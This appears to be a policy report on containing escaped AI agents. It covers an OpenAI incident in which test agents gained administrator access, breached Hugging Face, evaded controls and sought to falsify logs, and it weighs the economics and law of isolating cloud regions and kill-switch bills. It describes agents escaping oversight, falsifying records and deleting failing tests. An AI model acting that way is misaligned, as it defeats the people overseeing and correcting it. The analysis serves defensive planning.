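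On 19 July OpenAI stopped the first runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. During that time, agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI had launched these agents itself, so their number didn't grow through self-copying, but a population of copies that doubled every hour would have grown about 47-fold in the same period.

Removal took much longer. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported that every job using the internal model's family was shut down, but they found the last version six days later, ten days after the alert. It took that long even though this was a fairly easy example of case 1. The models ran on the developer's own computers, and the agents were trying to pass a test, not to survive a shutdown.

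### OpenAI's plan for automatic shutdown

OpenAI has since set time limits for its response. It is extending its use of programs that check an agent's written reasoning and actions for signs of danger, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning finding. For the most serious alerts, responders should then pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes. If both limits hold, about an hour passes between finding a problem and pausing the activity.

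Under this rule, the default when people are unsure is to pause the test, whereas on 27 June it was to let the test continue. OpenAI is also building tools that can halt every test of a given type across the company, and a system that would end a test if nobody answered an alert. It describes fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as its eventual goal.

OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved that monitoring after learning what these agents had done, so it may work less well against behaviour nobody has seen before. The plan also covers only OpenAI's own systems, where one company can detect the problem, decide what to do and do it. Isolating a region would involve carriers, cloud companies and probably a government, and each could add delay.

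### Circuit breakers and authorised escalation

Gruetzemacher distinguishes between automatic circuit breakers for accidents and authorised escalation for systems that resist control, because an interruption may not work equally well against both. It can end an accident, where the danger comes from speed and close connections between systems, but an adversarial system may adapt to the interruption or wait for the reset.

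| | Automatic circuit breaker | Authorised escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Accidents | Systems that resist control |
| Who or what starts it | A condition that people set beforehand | Officials, at higher levels for more severe measures |
| When it ends | Soon, after a check | Only after people verify that the threat is gone |
| Example in one facility | A limit on how fast agents can make decisions | Isolating one suspect system |
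| Example on a larger scale | Splitting a national network into parts | Denying computing and shutting down networks |

Gruetzemacher thinks companies and governments could introduce circuit breakers now without much political difficulty, because markets, power grids and nuclear reactors already use them. Preparing for escalation would be harder, because it would require the kind of authorisation governments use for national security.

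But this gives the slower response to the threat that may leave the least time. In Gruetzemacher's account, an escaped system is most vulnerable before it has built up redundancy. In case 2, where copies run on traceable rented machines, that might be the period before the system has rented from a second provider. If officials spend that period getting each level of approval, they may then need a much more drastic measure.

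Responders may also be unable to tell at first which kind of incident they face. The agents in July 2026 looked adversarial because they evaded controls, coordinated and sought ways to falsify the records of their actions. But they were trying to get a better test score, and they had come together largely by accident. A circuit breaker that only paused the test briefly would have been too weak, because after OpenAI rebuilt the package service in early July and resumed testing, the agents were back on the internet within about a day.

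A reasonable compromise is to start with small, easily reversed automatic measures, then let people decide whether to keep or extend them. For example, software could immediately pause the suspect agents, stop large outgoing transfers and block new server rentals. Officials would then have time to decide whether to isolate the region, and the system would have less opportunity to spread in the meantime.

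### Automatic triggers and false alarms

Real emergencies are rare, so even an accurate monitor will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks a million agent sessions a day and wrongly flags one harmless session in 10,000, which makes 100 false alarms a day. If a real emergency occurs once a year, there will be about 36,500 false alarms for each real one. A company could pause 100 sessions a day without much trouble, but nobody could isolate a region 100 times a day.

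If two monitors had to agree before raising an alarm, and their mistakes were independent, the false alarm rate would fall to one session in 100 million, or about one alarm every 100 days. But if each monitor caught half of real emergencies, the pair would catch only a quarter. Two monitors that read the same records would also tend to make the same mistakes, so the reduction in false alarms would be smaller in practice.

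Monitors miss a lot at present. Axios reports a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight attacks every time and never caught 20. The attacks were designed for the test, so the miss rate for ordinary misbehaviour may differ. Running the same monitor more often would not have helped with the 20 it always missed. An automatic trigger can speed up the response to a detected problem, but people still need to be able to order a stop when monitoring has detected nothing.

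Whether to act before a person has checked an alarm depends on three quantities: the probability p that it is genuine, the harm H that acting at once would prevent, and the cost C of acting on a false alarm. Acting at once is worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

To justify automatic action, an alarm needs only about a 1% chance of being genuine if C is a hundredth of H, but a better than even chance if C and H are equal. H depends heavily on how fast the system spreads. While a person spends 30 minutes checking an alarm, the number of copies grows by 41% if it doubles every hour, but by only about 1.5% if it doubles every day. The case for automatic action is therefore strongest when the system spreads fast and the measure is easy to reverse.

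Regional isolation would usually fail that test, because a false alarm would cut off hospitals and businesses as well as AI servers. It makes more sense to prepare the order automatically and have a named official approve or reject it within a short time limit.

The same reasoning applies when the trigger fails. Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers to disconnect by default if compromised, so that an AI system can't escape by disabling them. That is sensible for a cluster used to test dangerous models, but for a whole region it would mean that a software fault, or an attacker who tampered with the breaker, could cause the disconnection without any AI emergency.

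## What would isolation cost, and how could regions be reconnected?

Isolating several large cloud regions for two days could cost tens of billions of dollars, and most of the loss would fall on people and businesses with no connection to the AI system. Reconnecting the regions could take much longer than cutting them off, because a single surviving copy of the system may be enough to restart the emergency.

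### What stops working

In March 2026 the United Arab Emirates lost most of a cloud region without warning. Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres there, and another drone damaged a third data centre, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby (Fortune, 2026). The strikes disabled two of the three availability zones in the Emirates at once, so the zones couldn't back one another up as intended, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* reports that residents couldn't pay for a taxi, order food or check their bank balance. According to Fintech News, a fire had already led the authorities to cut power to one cluster of data centres.

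Isolation would leave the buildings and machines intact, so some local services would continue. A shop could still take a card payment if its own systems and those of the card network and the customer's bank were all inside the region. If any of them were outside, the payment would usually fail. Hospitals could lose access to patient records that they store elsewhere, and delivery companies could lose track of orders. Factories and water plants often have local controllers that keep the equipment running, but their engineers might be unable to monitor it remotely. Public safety, traffic control and military functions also depend on the internet, according to Vermeer.

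Responders would lose many of the same services. The University of Melbourne's *Why Iran can't afford to shut down the internet forever* notes that Iran's blocks on secure connections can disrupt company email and multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. An engineer who can't complete that login can't get into the machines that need inspecting. Iran gave senior officials special SIM cards with access to the global internet, according to Associated Press' *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). Responders to an AI emergency would need similar exemptions, and each exempted connection would have to be guarded.

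### What national shutdowns cost

Iran's shutdowns in 2026 are the longest recent example of a large economy losing most of its outside links. Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce put the direct loss at $30–40 million a day and the total, including indirect losses, at $70–80 million. ASL19's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) reaches a similar direct figure by multiplying the country's daily output by the digital economy's share of it:

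$371.2 billion ÷ 365 × 4% ≈ $41 million a day

This method assumes that the whole digital economy stops and everything else carries on. The first assumption is too pessimistic, because Iran's domestic network kept working and the government gradually let approved businesses back online. The second is too optimistic. An economist told DW that the disruption affects about 70% of all Iranian businesses in some way. The method also makes repeated shutdowns look cheaper, because it doesn't count businesses that earlier shutdowns destroyed. An Iranian official said that the digital share of the economy had fallen from 4.72% to about 4%, and earlier shutdowns may have caused part of that fall.

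Other estimates are much lower. An Iranian technology guild official, quoted in Iran Daily's *Shutdown shock*, estimated combined direct, indirect and opportunity losses at $10–15 million a day or more. The war makes all of these figures harder to interpret. Iranian officials say a million jobs have been lost, but Gulf News' *Internet blackout, sanctions and wartime disruption are crippling firms across sectors* describes workers affected by the shutdown, the fighting and sanctions all at once, and nobody has separated the effects of the three.

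Governments tend to shut down the internet during unrest, which also damages the economy. Internet Society (2025) describes a statistical method for separating the effect of the shutdown from that of the unrest. The method first predicts how long a country's shutdowns will last from conflicts, elections and previous shutdowns, then estimates how the predicted length relates to economic output. This works only if elections and previous shutdowns affect the economy solely by making new shutdowns more likely. That is doubtful, because an election can unsettle investors even without a shutdown.

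In the statistical method's worked example, a ten-day total shutdown in India costs about $83 million, or 0.03% of the country's output over that period. ASL19's method gives 4% for Iran, more than a hundred times as much. Some of the difference may arise because the statistical method averages over many past shutdowns, including local ones, but a gap this large still makes any single estimate of a national shutdown's cost unreliable.

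### What cloud outages cost

Estimates for cloud outages are more relevant to regions with many data centres, because they include losses to companies elsewhere. Most come from Parametrix, which insures companies against such outages and so has an interest in high estimates. Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* estimates that the October 2025 failure in Virginia cost US companies $500–650 million. The worst phase came at night in the United States, which limited the damage.

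Other estimates of the same outage's cost vary widely. The analytics firm CyberCube put insured losses at $38 million to $581 million, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Cloud Outage Exposes Corporate Risk of Vendor Dependency*. Insured losses exclude much of the cost, because policies often pay nothing for the first hours of an outage. The day after the outage, PC Gamer found estimates ranging from $75 million an hour to hundreds of billions of dollars.

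Estimates for longer outages come only from models. Parametrix's *Fortune 500 vulnerable to cloud risks, could suffer losses over $20 billion* (2023) estimates what the 500 largest American companies would lose if Amazon's Virginia region, or several Amazon regions, stopped working. Carrier Management (2023) reports the model's estimate for a 48-hour outage of several regions. The table also includes the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a security company's faulty update disabled computers around the world. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) found the largest losses in health care, followed by banking and airlines.

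| Event or scenario | Estimated loss | Whose losses |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon outage, October 2025 | $500–650 million | US companies |
| CrowdStrike failure, July 2024 | $5.4 billion | Fortune 500 without Microsoft |
| Amazon's Virginia region down for 24 hours (model) | $3.4 billion | Fortune 500 |
| The same for 48 hours (model) | $7.8 billion | Fortune 500 |
| Several Amazon regions down for 24 hours (model) | $9.5 billion | Fortune 500 |
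| The same for 48 hours (model) | $20.2 billion | Fortune 500 |

The modelled loss for Virginia is about $140 million an hour. Spread over roughly ten hours of serious disruption, the real outage cost $50–65 million an hour, less than half as much. But the model assumes all essential services stop, whereas many servers in Virginia kept running. Losses from full isolation would probably be closer to the modelled figure, at least for customers outside the region.

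The model also leaves out a lot. Parametrix's *Cloud Outage and the Fortune 500* estimates that health care services would lose the most in a 24-hour outage in Virginia, but it counts only lost money, not harm to patients. The analysis excludes smaller businesses and, as Parametrix acknowledges, companies that depend on a cloud provider through another firm. In an older model of a top cloud provider's failure, Verisk attributed 63% of a $15 billion loss to companies outside the thousand largest. If a similar share applied to the 48-hour loss of several regions, the total would be about $55 billion. This figure combines two different models, so it is only a rough indication of scale.

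### Severity classes

The three classes of containment measures that Gruetzemacher distinguishes also differ in what they require.

| Class | What it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Measures within one facility, such as isolating a suspect system | Usually only the developer |
| 1 | Shutting down computing clusters or cloud regions, cutting networks, disabling robots | Infrastructure that the system depends on and the authorities can reach |
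| 2 | Emergency shutdown of power, production and other critical infrastructure over a wide area | Very high confidence that the threat is real, and approval at the highest political level |

Isolating a region belongs in Class 1. Blacking out a large region would be close to Class 2. Gruetzemacher would reserve Class 2 measures for an imminent threat to human control, because they would almost certainly be catastrophic themselves and could disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people.

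Gruetzemacher expects responses to jump from one data centre to a great many, because an incident too big to contain at one site would probably involve many copies or many cooperating agents. Officials might then have to choose between a measure that costs one company a few million dollars and one that costs a country billions.

The July 2026 incident is weak evidence against such a sharp jump. OpenAI's agents got into another company's systems, yet the two companies stopped them without isolating a region. The size of the response may therefore depend less on the number of sites than on whether the people who control them cooperate. But this was a case 1 incident, so it provides little evidence about copies on unlisted machines.

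Gruetzemacher suggests, as a rough threshold, using a class of measures once the incident's damage roughly equals the damage those measures would cause. This is reasonable if officials are sure that the threat is real and that the measures will work, but in most emergencies they wouldn't be sure of either.

### A rule for deciding

A simple rule takes both doubts into account. Officials should isolate a region if

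p × s × H > C

Here p is the probability that the alarm is genuine, H is the harm the AI system would do without isolation, s is the share of that harm that isolation would prevent, and C is the cost of isolation. The region bears that cost whether or not the alarm is genuine.

Suppose isolation costs $50 billion, the harm would be $1 trillion, and isolation would avert half of it. The threshold is

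p > 50 ÷ (0.5 × 1,000) = 10%

The result depends heavily on s, which may be the hardest number to estimate. If most copies are already outside the region and isolation would avert only 5% of the harm, the threshold rises to 100%, so isolation isn't worth its cost even if the alarm is certain to be genuine. This is the main economic argument against regional isolation in case 3, where copies are scattered over unlisted machines.

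Officials also have to compare isolation with cheaper measures. Suppose that revoking credentials and shutting down suspect servers would avert 40% of the harm for $1 billion. If adding isolation raised that share to 50%, the $50 billion spent on it would avert only another 10% of the harm, and the threshold would be 50%.

Officials could also wait. Suppose investigators could establish within six hours whether the alarm is genuine, but by then isolation would avert only 30% of the harm instead of 50%. In billions of dollars, the expected net benefit is 500p − 50 for isolating at once and 250p for waiting, because officials who wait pay for isolation only if the alarm is genuine. Waiting is therefore better if p is below 20%. If the system spreads so fast that isolation after six hours would avert only 10% of the harm, isolating at once is better when p is above about 11%.

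The rule omits some important things, including deaths. Officials could assign deaths a dollar value, as the US Department of Transportation does when it values a prevented death at roughly $13 million. A thousand deaths caused by isolation would then add $13 billion to its cost and raise the threshold from 10% to 12.6%. But many people would refuse to equate the death of a patient whose hospital lost its records with a retailer's financial loss.

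It also works badly for irreversible harm. If H is $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, the threshold in the first example falls to 0.1%. Human extinction would be worse than any sum of money, so a vague story about extinction could justify isolation on almost no evidence. A sensible policy would therefore require some minimum evidence, however large the possible harm. But it can't require certainty, because isolation might no longer help by the time officials were certain.

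Finally, C covers only one use of the power to isolate a region. If governments later use the same power against protesters, C understates the harm, which may fall on people the original decision did not protect.

### Why removal has to come first

Gruetzemacher writes that reconnecting a region before the AI is removed "essentially resets the clock". For example, if a search removes 999 of 1,000 copies and the number of copies doubles daily after the links return, there will be about 1,000 again in ten days. If the number doubles hourly, it will take ten hours.

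While regions are isolated, responders can revoke stolen credentials and repair the flaws that let the system spread, so reconnecting needn't recreate the original situation. These fixes may matter as much as the search for surviving copies, because a copy that can't reach new machines can't multiply. But Gruetzemacher warns that an adversarial system could also have learned from its first attempt.

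### Inspecting and rebuilding

Computer-security teams often rebuild a compromised machine instead of trying to clean it. For an isolated region, the work might go as follows:

1. Staff keep the outside links closed and separate the machines inside from one another. If the power is off, they disable the networks before restoring it, so that nothing can communicate when the machines restart.
2. They start each machine from trusted, read-only software, because its own software could conceal a copy. Gruetzemacher suggests that AI data centres could have a special "safe mode" for this purpose.
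3. They save evidence and search for model weights, unfamiliar programs and unauthorised accounts.
4. They erase the disks, reinstall the software from trusted sources and issue new credentials.
5. They restore the owner's data, if possible from backups that predate the incident, after checking them for weights and programs.

Rebuilding can remove even a copy that nobody has recognised, but it is slow. After the NotPetya attack, Maersk took about ten days to reinstall roughly 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, and a region may contain thousands of companies. They would all need trusted software and skilled staff at the same time, and the software would have to be inside the region already.

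In case 1, the developer can work from a list of its servers and backups. In case 2, where copies of the system run on traceable rented machines, the cloud provider can erase the servers but has to return its customers' data, which might include a copy. In case 3, inspectors would have to examine home computers, old disks and portable drives, many of which they would never find.

Gruetzemacher thinks the AI tools that Vermeer proposed for hunting a rogue system would be more useful for removing it than for containing it, because they can't immediately cut off its computing and power. But Gruetzemacher expects that such a tool would have to be about as unconstrained as the rogue system, so responders could end up with a second system to control.

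### The chance of missing a copy

A very good inspection can still miss a copy when there are many. Suppose a region contains 1,000 copies and inspectors have an independent 99.9% chance of finding each one. The chance that they find them all is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of missing at least one is about 63%. To bring that below 5%, they would need a 99.995% chance of finding each copy.

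A second inspection with the same success rate would reduce the chance of missing any copy to about 0.1% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but they probably wouldn't be. If one copy in 2,000 is of a kind that neither inspection can detect, the chance of missing at least one stays at about 39% however often inspectors repeat the search. A different method would work better the second time, such as rebuilding machines that have already passed a search.

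Inspectors could measure their success rate by hiding harmless test files and counting how many their colleagues find. If the colleagues found all of 3,000 files, the inspectors could be 95% confident of a success rate of at least 99.9%. Demonstrating 99.995% would take about 60,000 files. The test would measure only how well inspectors find files hidden by people, and an AI system might hide its copies better.

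### Returning in stages

Reconnecting a region in parts is safer because no inspection is certain to find everything. Suppose responders divide the region into 20 zones, reconnect one and watch it for two days. If a surviving copy becomes active, they can cut that zone off again without having exposed the other 19. Reconnecting one zone at a time would take 40 days. Doubling the number of new zones at each stage (1, 2, 4, 8 and then the last 5) would take ten days but expose more zones at once in the later stages.

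Staged reconnection works best against copies that act soon after the links return. A dormant copy could pass every stage, so responders would want to keep some restrictions after the observation period ends. They could limit outgoing transfers, block the rental of new AI servers and keep a tested way to cut each zone off again. They could also reconnect hospitals, payment systems and utilities before AI data centres, since the ordinary servers those services use are less able to run a large model.

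Iran's experience shows that reconnection can be gradual. In April 2026 the government began to give selected businesses access through a programme called Pro Internet, and the Chamber of Commerce said it would invite 91,000 holders of commercial cards to register. In late May, just after general access returned, the Associated Press reported that connectivity was at 86% of its earlier level but traffic was at only about 40%. ASL19 expects that many small firms will have closed for good, so reconnecting a region may not end its losses.

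The decision rule can also be used to decide when to stop searching. Suppose another day of isolation costs $10 billion and a surviving copy would do $100 billion of harm on average. If another day of inspection reduces the chance of missing a copy from 63% to 39%, it prevents an expected $24 billion of harm and is worth doing. A reduction of only five percentage points would prevent an expected $5 billion, which is less than the cost of the day. The daily cost may also rise as isolation continues. In Parametrix's model of the Virginia region, the first day costs $3.4 billion and the second $4.4 billion, and Gruetzemacher warns that disruptions lasting days could break supply chains.

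### Preparing society for a disconnection

Gruetzemacher proposes making society more resilient to containment measures, so that a shutdown does less harm. Food supply is the first priority because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global disaster, although no government has acted on their work. Medicines and electricity are also priorities. Gruetzemacher notes that losing natural gas in midwinter could be especially dangerous in cold countries.

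Regions could also prepare for isolation by keeping printed or local copies of patient records, using card terminals that accept small payments offline, and training staff to operate water and power plants by hand. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations to plan for losing access to AI tools. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues more broadly that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy.

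Ordinary cloud backup is only a partial solution. In the Emirates, customers with a backup in another region could switch to it. But people whose own region has been cut off can't use a backup abroad, so essential services would also need to run entirely inside each region. This would require duplicate equipment and keeping data up to date in more places.

Preparation lowers the threshold for isolation by reducing C. If it cuts the cost of isolation from $50 billion to $25 billion, the threshold in the first example falls from 10% to 5%. Gruetzemacher sees this as an advantage, because officials would be more willing to act in a real emergency, and an AI system that expected them to act might be less likely to attempt a takeover. The deterrent effect is speculative, since it depends on how the system assesses its chances. A lower threshold would also lead to more disconnections over false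 alarms.

Keeping regions permanently ready for isolation also costs money. If preparation costs $5 billion a year and saves $25 billion each time a region is isolated, it pays for itself only if isolation happens at least once every five years. Preparations are much easier to justify if they are also useful in other emergencies. Local patient records and offline payments, for example, would have helped after the drone strikes in the Emirates, and would help after a storm or a cable failure.

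A more serious objection is that governments could misuse the ability to disconnect a region. They already shut down the internet often. Schneier on Security's *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (2025) counts 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024 and at least 244 more in 2025. Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* finds that controlling information was the most common reason that year, and that governments increasingly cited security concerns even when there were no protests or elections. Iran first cut its links in January 2026, during protests that it crushed by force, and later called the shutdown a military necessity.

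An AI emergency could be an especially convenient excuse for a shutdown, because the evidence might be secret and few outsiders could check it. Internet Society (2026) already finds it increasingly hard to tell deliberate shutdowns from other disruptions. Governments that regularly shut down the internet would gain little new power from preparing for AI emergencies. The risk is greater in countries such as the United States, where many independent networks now make a national shutdown difficult. Every later government could use a system that removed this obstacle, and so could anyone who broke into it.

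Governments could reduce the cost and the danger by preparing to isolate AI data centres without cutting off the households and businesses around them. Such a system would do little to silence protesters, because their phones would keep working. It would suit case 1 and much of case 2, but in case 3 the copies could be on the home and office computers that stay connected.

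## What powers and agreements would have to exist beforehand?

Responders can disconnect a region quickly only if the law already establishes who may order it and who must obey. The United States has no such arrangement for an AI emergency. The main bills before Congress would bind AI companies, but not the carriers and utilities that control most of a region's links and electricity. Disconnecting regions in several countries would also require agreements between governments.

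### What an order needs

Suppose investigators trace an AI agent to rented servers in several data centres around one city, and an official orders nine carriers to close 64 named links for 24 hours from 14:00 today. An engineer on duty at one carrier has to decide whether the order is genuine, whether the official has the power to issue it, and whether customers could sue the company for complying. If nobody has settled these points beforehand, the engineer will probably call a lawyer while the agent keeps running.

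The law has to define the condition that permits an order, called the trigger. A reasonable trigger would require specific evidence, for example that an agent is still working on other companies' servers after its developer has tried to stop it. Officials could then act before anyone died, but not on mere suspicion, which would let them use the power almost whenever they liked. The law also has to name the official who decides and at least one deputy.

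That official needs a list of who controls each link and power supply. According to Feldgoise and colleagues, officials issuing an order have to match what they know about an incident to the right measure. They have to find out where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it has worked. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer may only have to block the criminal's access. If an agent has escaped without its operator noticing, officials may need several broader measures at once, each controlled by someone different. Their short explainer doesn't test whether the people who control these measures could act in time, but its questions would be a good basis for a drill.

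Companies that comply need protection from lawsuits, because closing a link can break contracts with everyone who uses it. The protection should cover only what the order requires, so a carrier that carelessly disconnects a hospital in another region is still liable. Officials also need a way to verify compliance, such as inspections and tests from both ends of each link.

Companies affected by an isolation order should be able to appeal quickly, but the order should stay in force during the appeal. It should also expire on a fixed date unless officials renew it with fresh evidence. Without an end date, the isolation could drag on because someone would have to risk blame for reconnecting too early.

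The United States already has a procedure like this for mobile phones. After the London bombings of July 2005, officials shut down phone service in New York's road tunnels, and the following year the government and carriers agreed on Standard Operating Procedure 303. Designated state or federal officials can request a shutdown of anything from one tunnel to a whole metropolitan area. A federal coordination centre questions them about whether the shutdown is necessary, then contacts the carriers and confirms that the request is genuine. A similar process restores service. The procedure covers only wireless networks, which carry little of the traffic between data centres, and critics have questioned its legal basis. Still, it is evidence that carriers and officials can agree beforehand on how to authenticate and reverse a regional shutdown.

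### What US law allows now

There is no equivalent for the power supply of a data centre. Colgan and colleagues identify five ways in which an order to cut a rogue system's power could fail, including backup power, difficulty locating the hardware, and legal and institutional uncertainties. According to Heatmap, grid rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial facility, or for the possibility that something happening autonomously in a computing facility could affect people thousands of miles away.

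Since 2015 the Federal Power Act has let the energy secretary order emergency measures once the president declares a grid security emergency. This power covers only dangers to the grid itself, from a cyberattack, an electromagnetic pulse or a solar storm. An AI agent that extorted money from hospitals wouldn't qualify, and it is unclear whether one that attacked the grid would justify cutting off a particular customer's power. The law still has features worth copying. Orders expire after 15 days unless the government renews them, and a utility doesn't violate the Act's own rules if it has to depart from them to comply with an order.

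The closest federal power for cutting network links is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. It lets the president close wire communication facilities, but only after proclaiming that a war or threat of war exists. No president has used it to shut down the internet, and lawyers could dispute whether a rogue AI system amounts to a threat of war.

If private companies won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side. But the government first needs a legal claim against somebody, and an order against the firm that runs the agent wouldn't automatically bind the utility and every carrier.

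The evidence might be misleading too. In the colocation example described earlier, the agent gives falsified logs to the firm that operates it, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The firm might then sincerely tell the judge that there was no emergency. The agent also creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach, which would make it hard to write an order that covered everything.

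Courts have helped stop malicious software before. In April 2011, the US Justice Department obtained a restraining order against the operators of Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers. The order let the government replace the network's command servers and instruct infected machines in the United States to stop running the malware. Since December 2016, a federal judge has been able to issue a single warrant for remotely searching hacked computers in five or more judicial districts. Such a warrant could help in case 3, where copies are scattered over unlisted machines. But the government could stop Coreflood through its command servers, and it had time to prepare its case in secret. An AI system that was spreading and resisting removal might not be controllable that way, and might not leave the government time to prepare.

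These legal gaps matter most for the moderately dangerous system that Colgan and colleagues have in mind. They suggest that people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if civilisation were threatened. Even then, officials would need the list of links and a way to convince carriers that the order was genuine.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would fill part of the gap. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) noted that OpenAI had announced days earlier that one of its models had gone rogue. But the sponsors' text is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, so the sponsors had evidently begun work before the incident became public.

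*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, describes a bill that would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down the most powerful systems. The bill's text would require companies to be able to stop inference, end or suspend users' access, and shut a system down, but it is weaker on throttling. The Department of Homeland Security would only have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to an earlier version.

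The Act covers a company if it operates a covered AI system or a product that incorporates one, offers that system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. A system is covered if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. If an H100 chip costs $2 an hour to rent, $100 million pays for about 23,000 of them for 90 days.

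These conditions exclude many potentially dangerous systems. A developer that publishes its weights but sells no service would be exempt, as would a new company that hasn't yet earned much. A more efficient developer might also train an equally capable system for less than $100 million. The department would have to revise both definitions every year, considering systems' capabilities and how developers distribute the weights. It could therefore close some of these gaps without returning to Congress.

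The department could issue an emergency order once it determined that a covered incident had occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by a system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring or a shutdown mechanism
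- a loss-of-control scenario, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

The last two would let the department act before anybody was hurt, but they are very broad. For example, a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. The main safeguard is that the department's response would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

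All four exclude events during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws) "or other structured testing". This makes sense for ordinary tests. If researchers tempt a model to resist shutdown and it does, they have a useful result, not an emergency. But the July 2026 incident also began in a structured test, so it is unclear whether the Act would have applied. The text defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the department could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents reached the internet. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still in "other structured testing", which the text doesn't define. Congress could remove the ambiguity by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects anything outside the test environment.

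The table compares the Act with what an order to isolate a region would need.

| Part of the order | What the Act provides | What regional isolation would need |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident that has already occurred | Evidence that narrower measures can't contain the system in time |
| Who decides | The homeland security secretary, through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | The same or a similar official, with deputies and advice from telecoms and grid regulators |
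| Who must obey | Large AI companies | Carriers, internet exchanges, cloud companies, data centre owners and utilities |
| Liability | No protection from lawsuits | Protection for companies that follow the order |
| Verification | The company confirms compliance, and the department checks through audits, system data or inspections | Tests from both ends of each link; meters or inspectors inside buildings if power is off |
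| Appeal | A petition to the department within 48 hours and a decision within five days; companies have 60 days to go to court | A decision within about a day |
| End date | None | Expiry after a day or two unless officials renew the order |

An appeal to the department could take a week, and the order stays in force during the appeal. If the department doesn't respond, the appeal counts as refused. A week's wait may be tolerable when one company has withdrawn one model, but it would be far too slow for an isolated region, where even a two-day disconnection could cost tens of billions of dollars. An order with no end date is also less serious for a model, because customers can often switch to a competitor.

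A company that defied an emergency order could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day. The maximum daily penalty would equal about 15 days' revenue for a company that earned $500 million a year from its AI system, but only about 15% of a day's revenue for one that earned $50 billion. The department would also have to hold a hearing before imposing the penalty, so it might do little to deter a large company determined to keep a system running. The attorney general could ask a court to enforce the order, but that would bring back the delay that the Act is supposed to avoid.

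The Act's most important limitation for regional disconnection is that it doesn't bind carriers, internet exchanges or utilities as such. A carrier that transmits a model's answers doesn't operate the model, and neither does the company that sells electricity to its servers. A large cloud company might be covered because it sells access to AI models. An order "may include" the four listed actions, which suggests that others are possible, so the department might try to order the company to close its private backbone. But the company could object that the power concerns its own AI system, not the network of a whole region.

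In case 1, where a system runs only in known data centres, this limitation may not matter, because an order to the developer could stop every copy. It would matter a great deal in the colocation example. The developer might be large enough for the Act to cover it, but it doesn't control the adapted agent. The mid-sized firm that runs the agent might earn far less than $500 million from it, and the building's owner doesn't operate an AI system at all. The department could therefore have a valid order but nobody suitable to send it to. Colgan and colleagues make the same criticism of current proposals in general, which they think focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it.

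### Other bills and orders

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, apparently S. 5417, would leave the decision to the companies. Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy wanted every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch that its developer would activate. This avoids giving the government new authority, but it would not help if a developer refused to act, which is one of the failures that would make a power cut-off necessary.

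Kennedy tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent on 16 September 2026, but the attempt failed. Any single senator can block that procedure, so the failure doesn't show how many senators supported the bill. Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, called the attempt the latest of several failed efforts to advance AI legislation.

Paul objected that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing such a broad requirement. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI. Kennedy refused because another study could cause further delay. Lieu and Moran's revenue and computing thresholds address part of Paul's objection, since they would exempt a small medical company. But if that company's software relied on a large commercial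 model, an order against the model would still disable the software. Moving users to an earlier version would help here, so it might be better to require this than to leave it optional.

On 24 September Representative Tom Kean introduced a House bill with the same title as Kennedy's. His announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the same basic requirement that developers install an emergency kill switch. Senator Bernie Sanders's more drastic bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The department could maintain contact lists and run drills, but banning superintelligence wouldn't by itself give anyone the power to disconnect a region if someone broke the ban.

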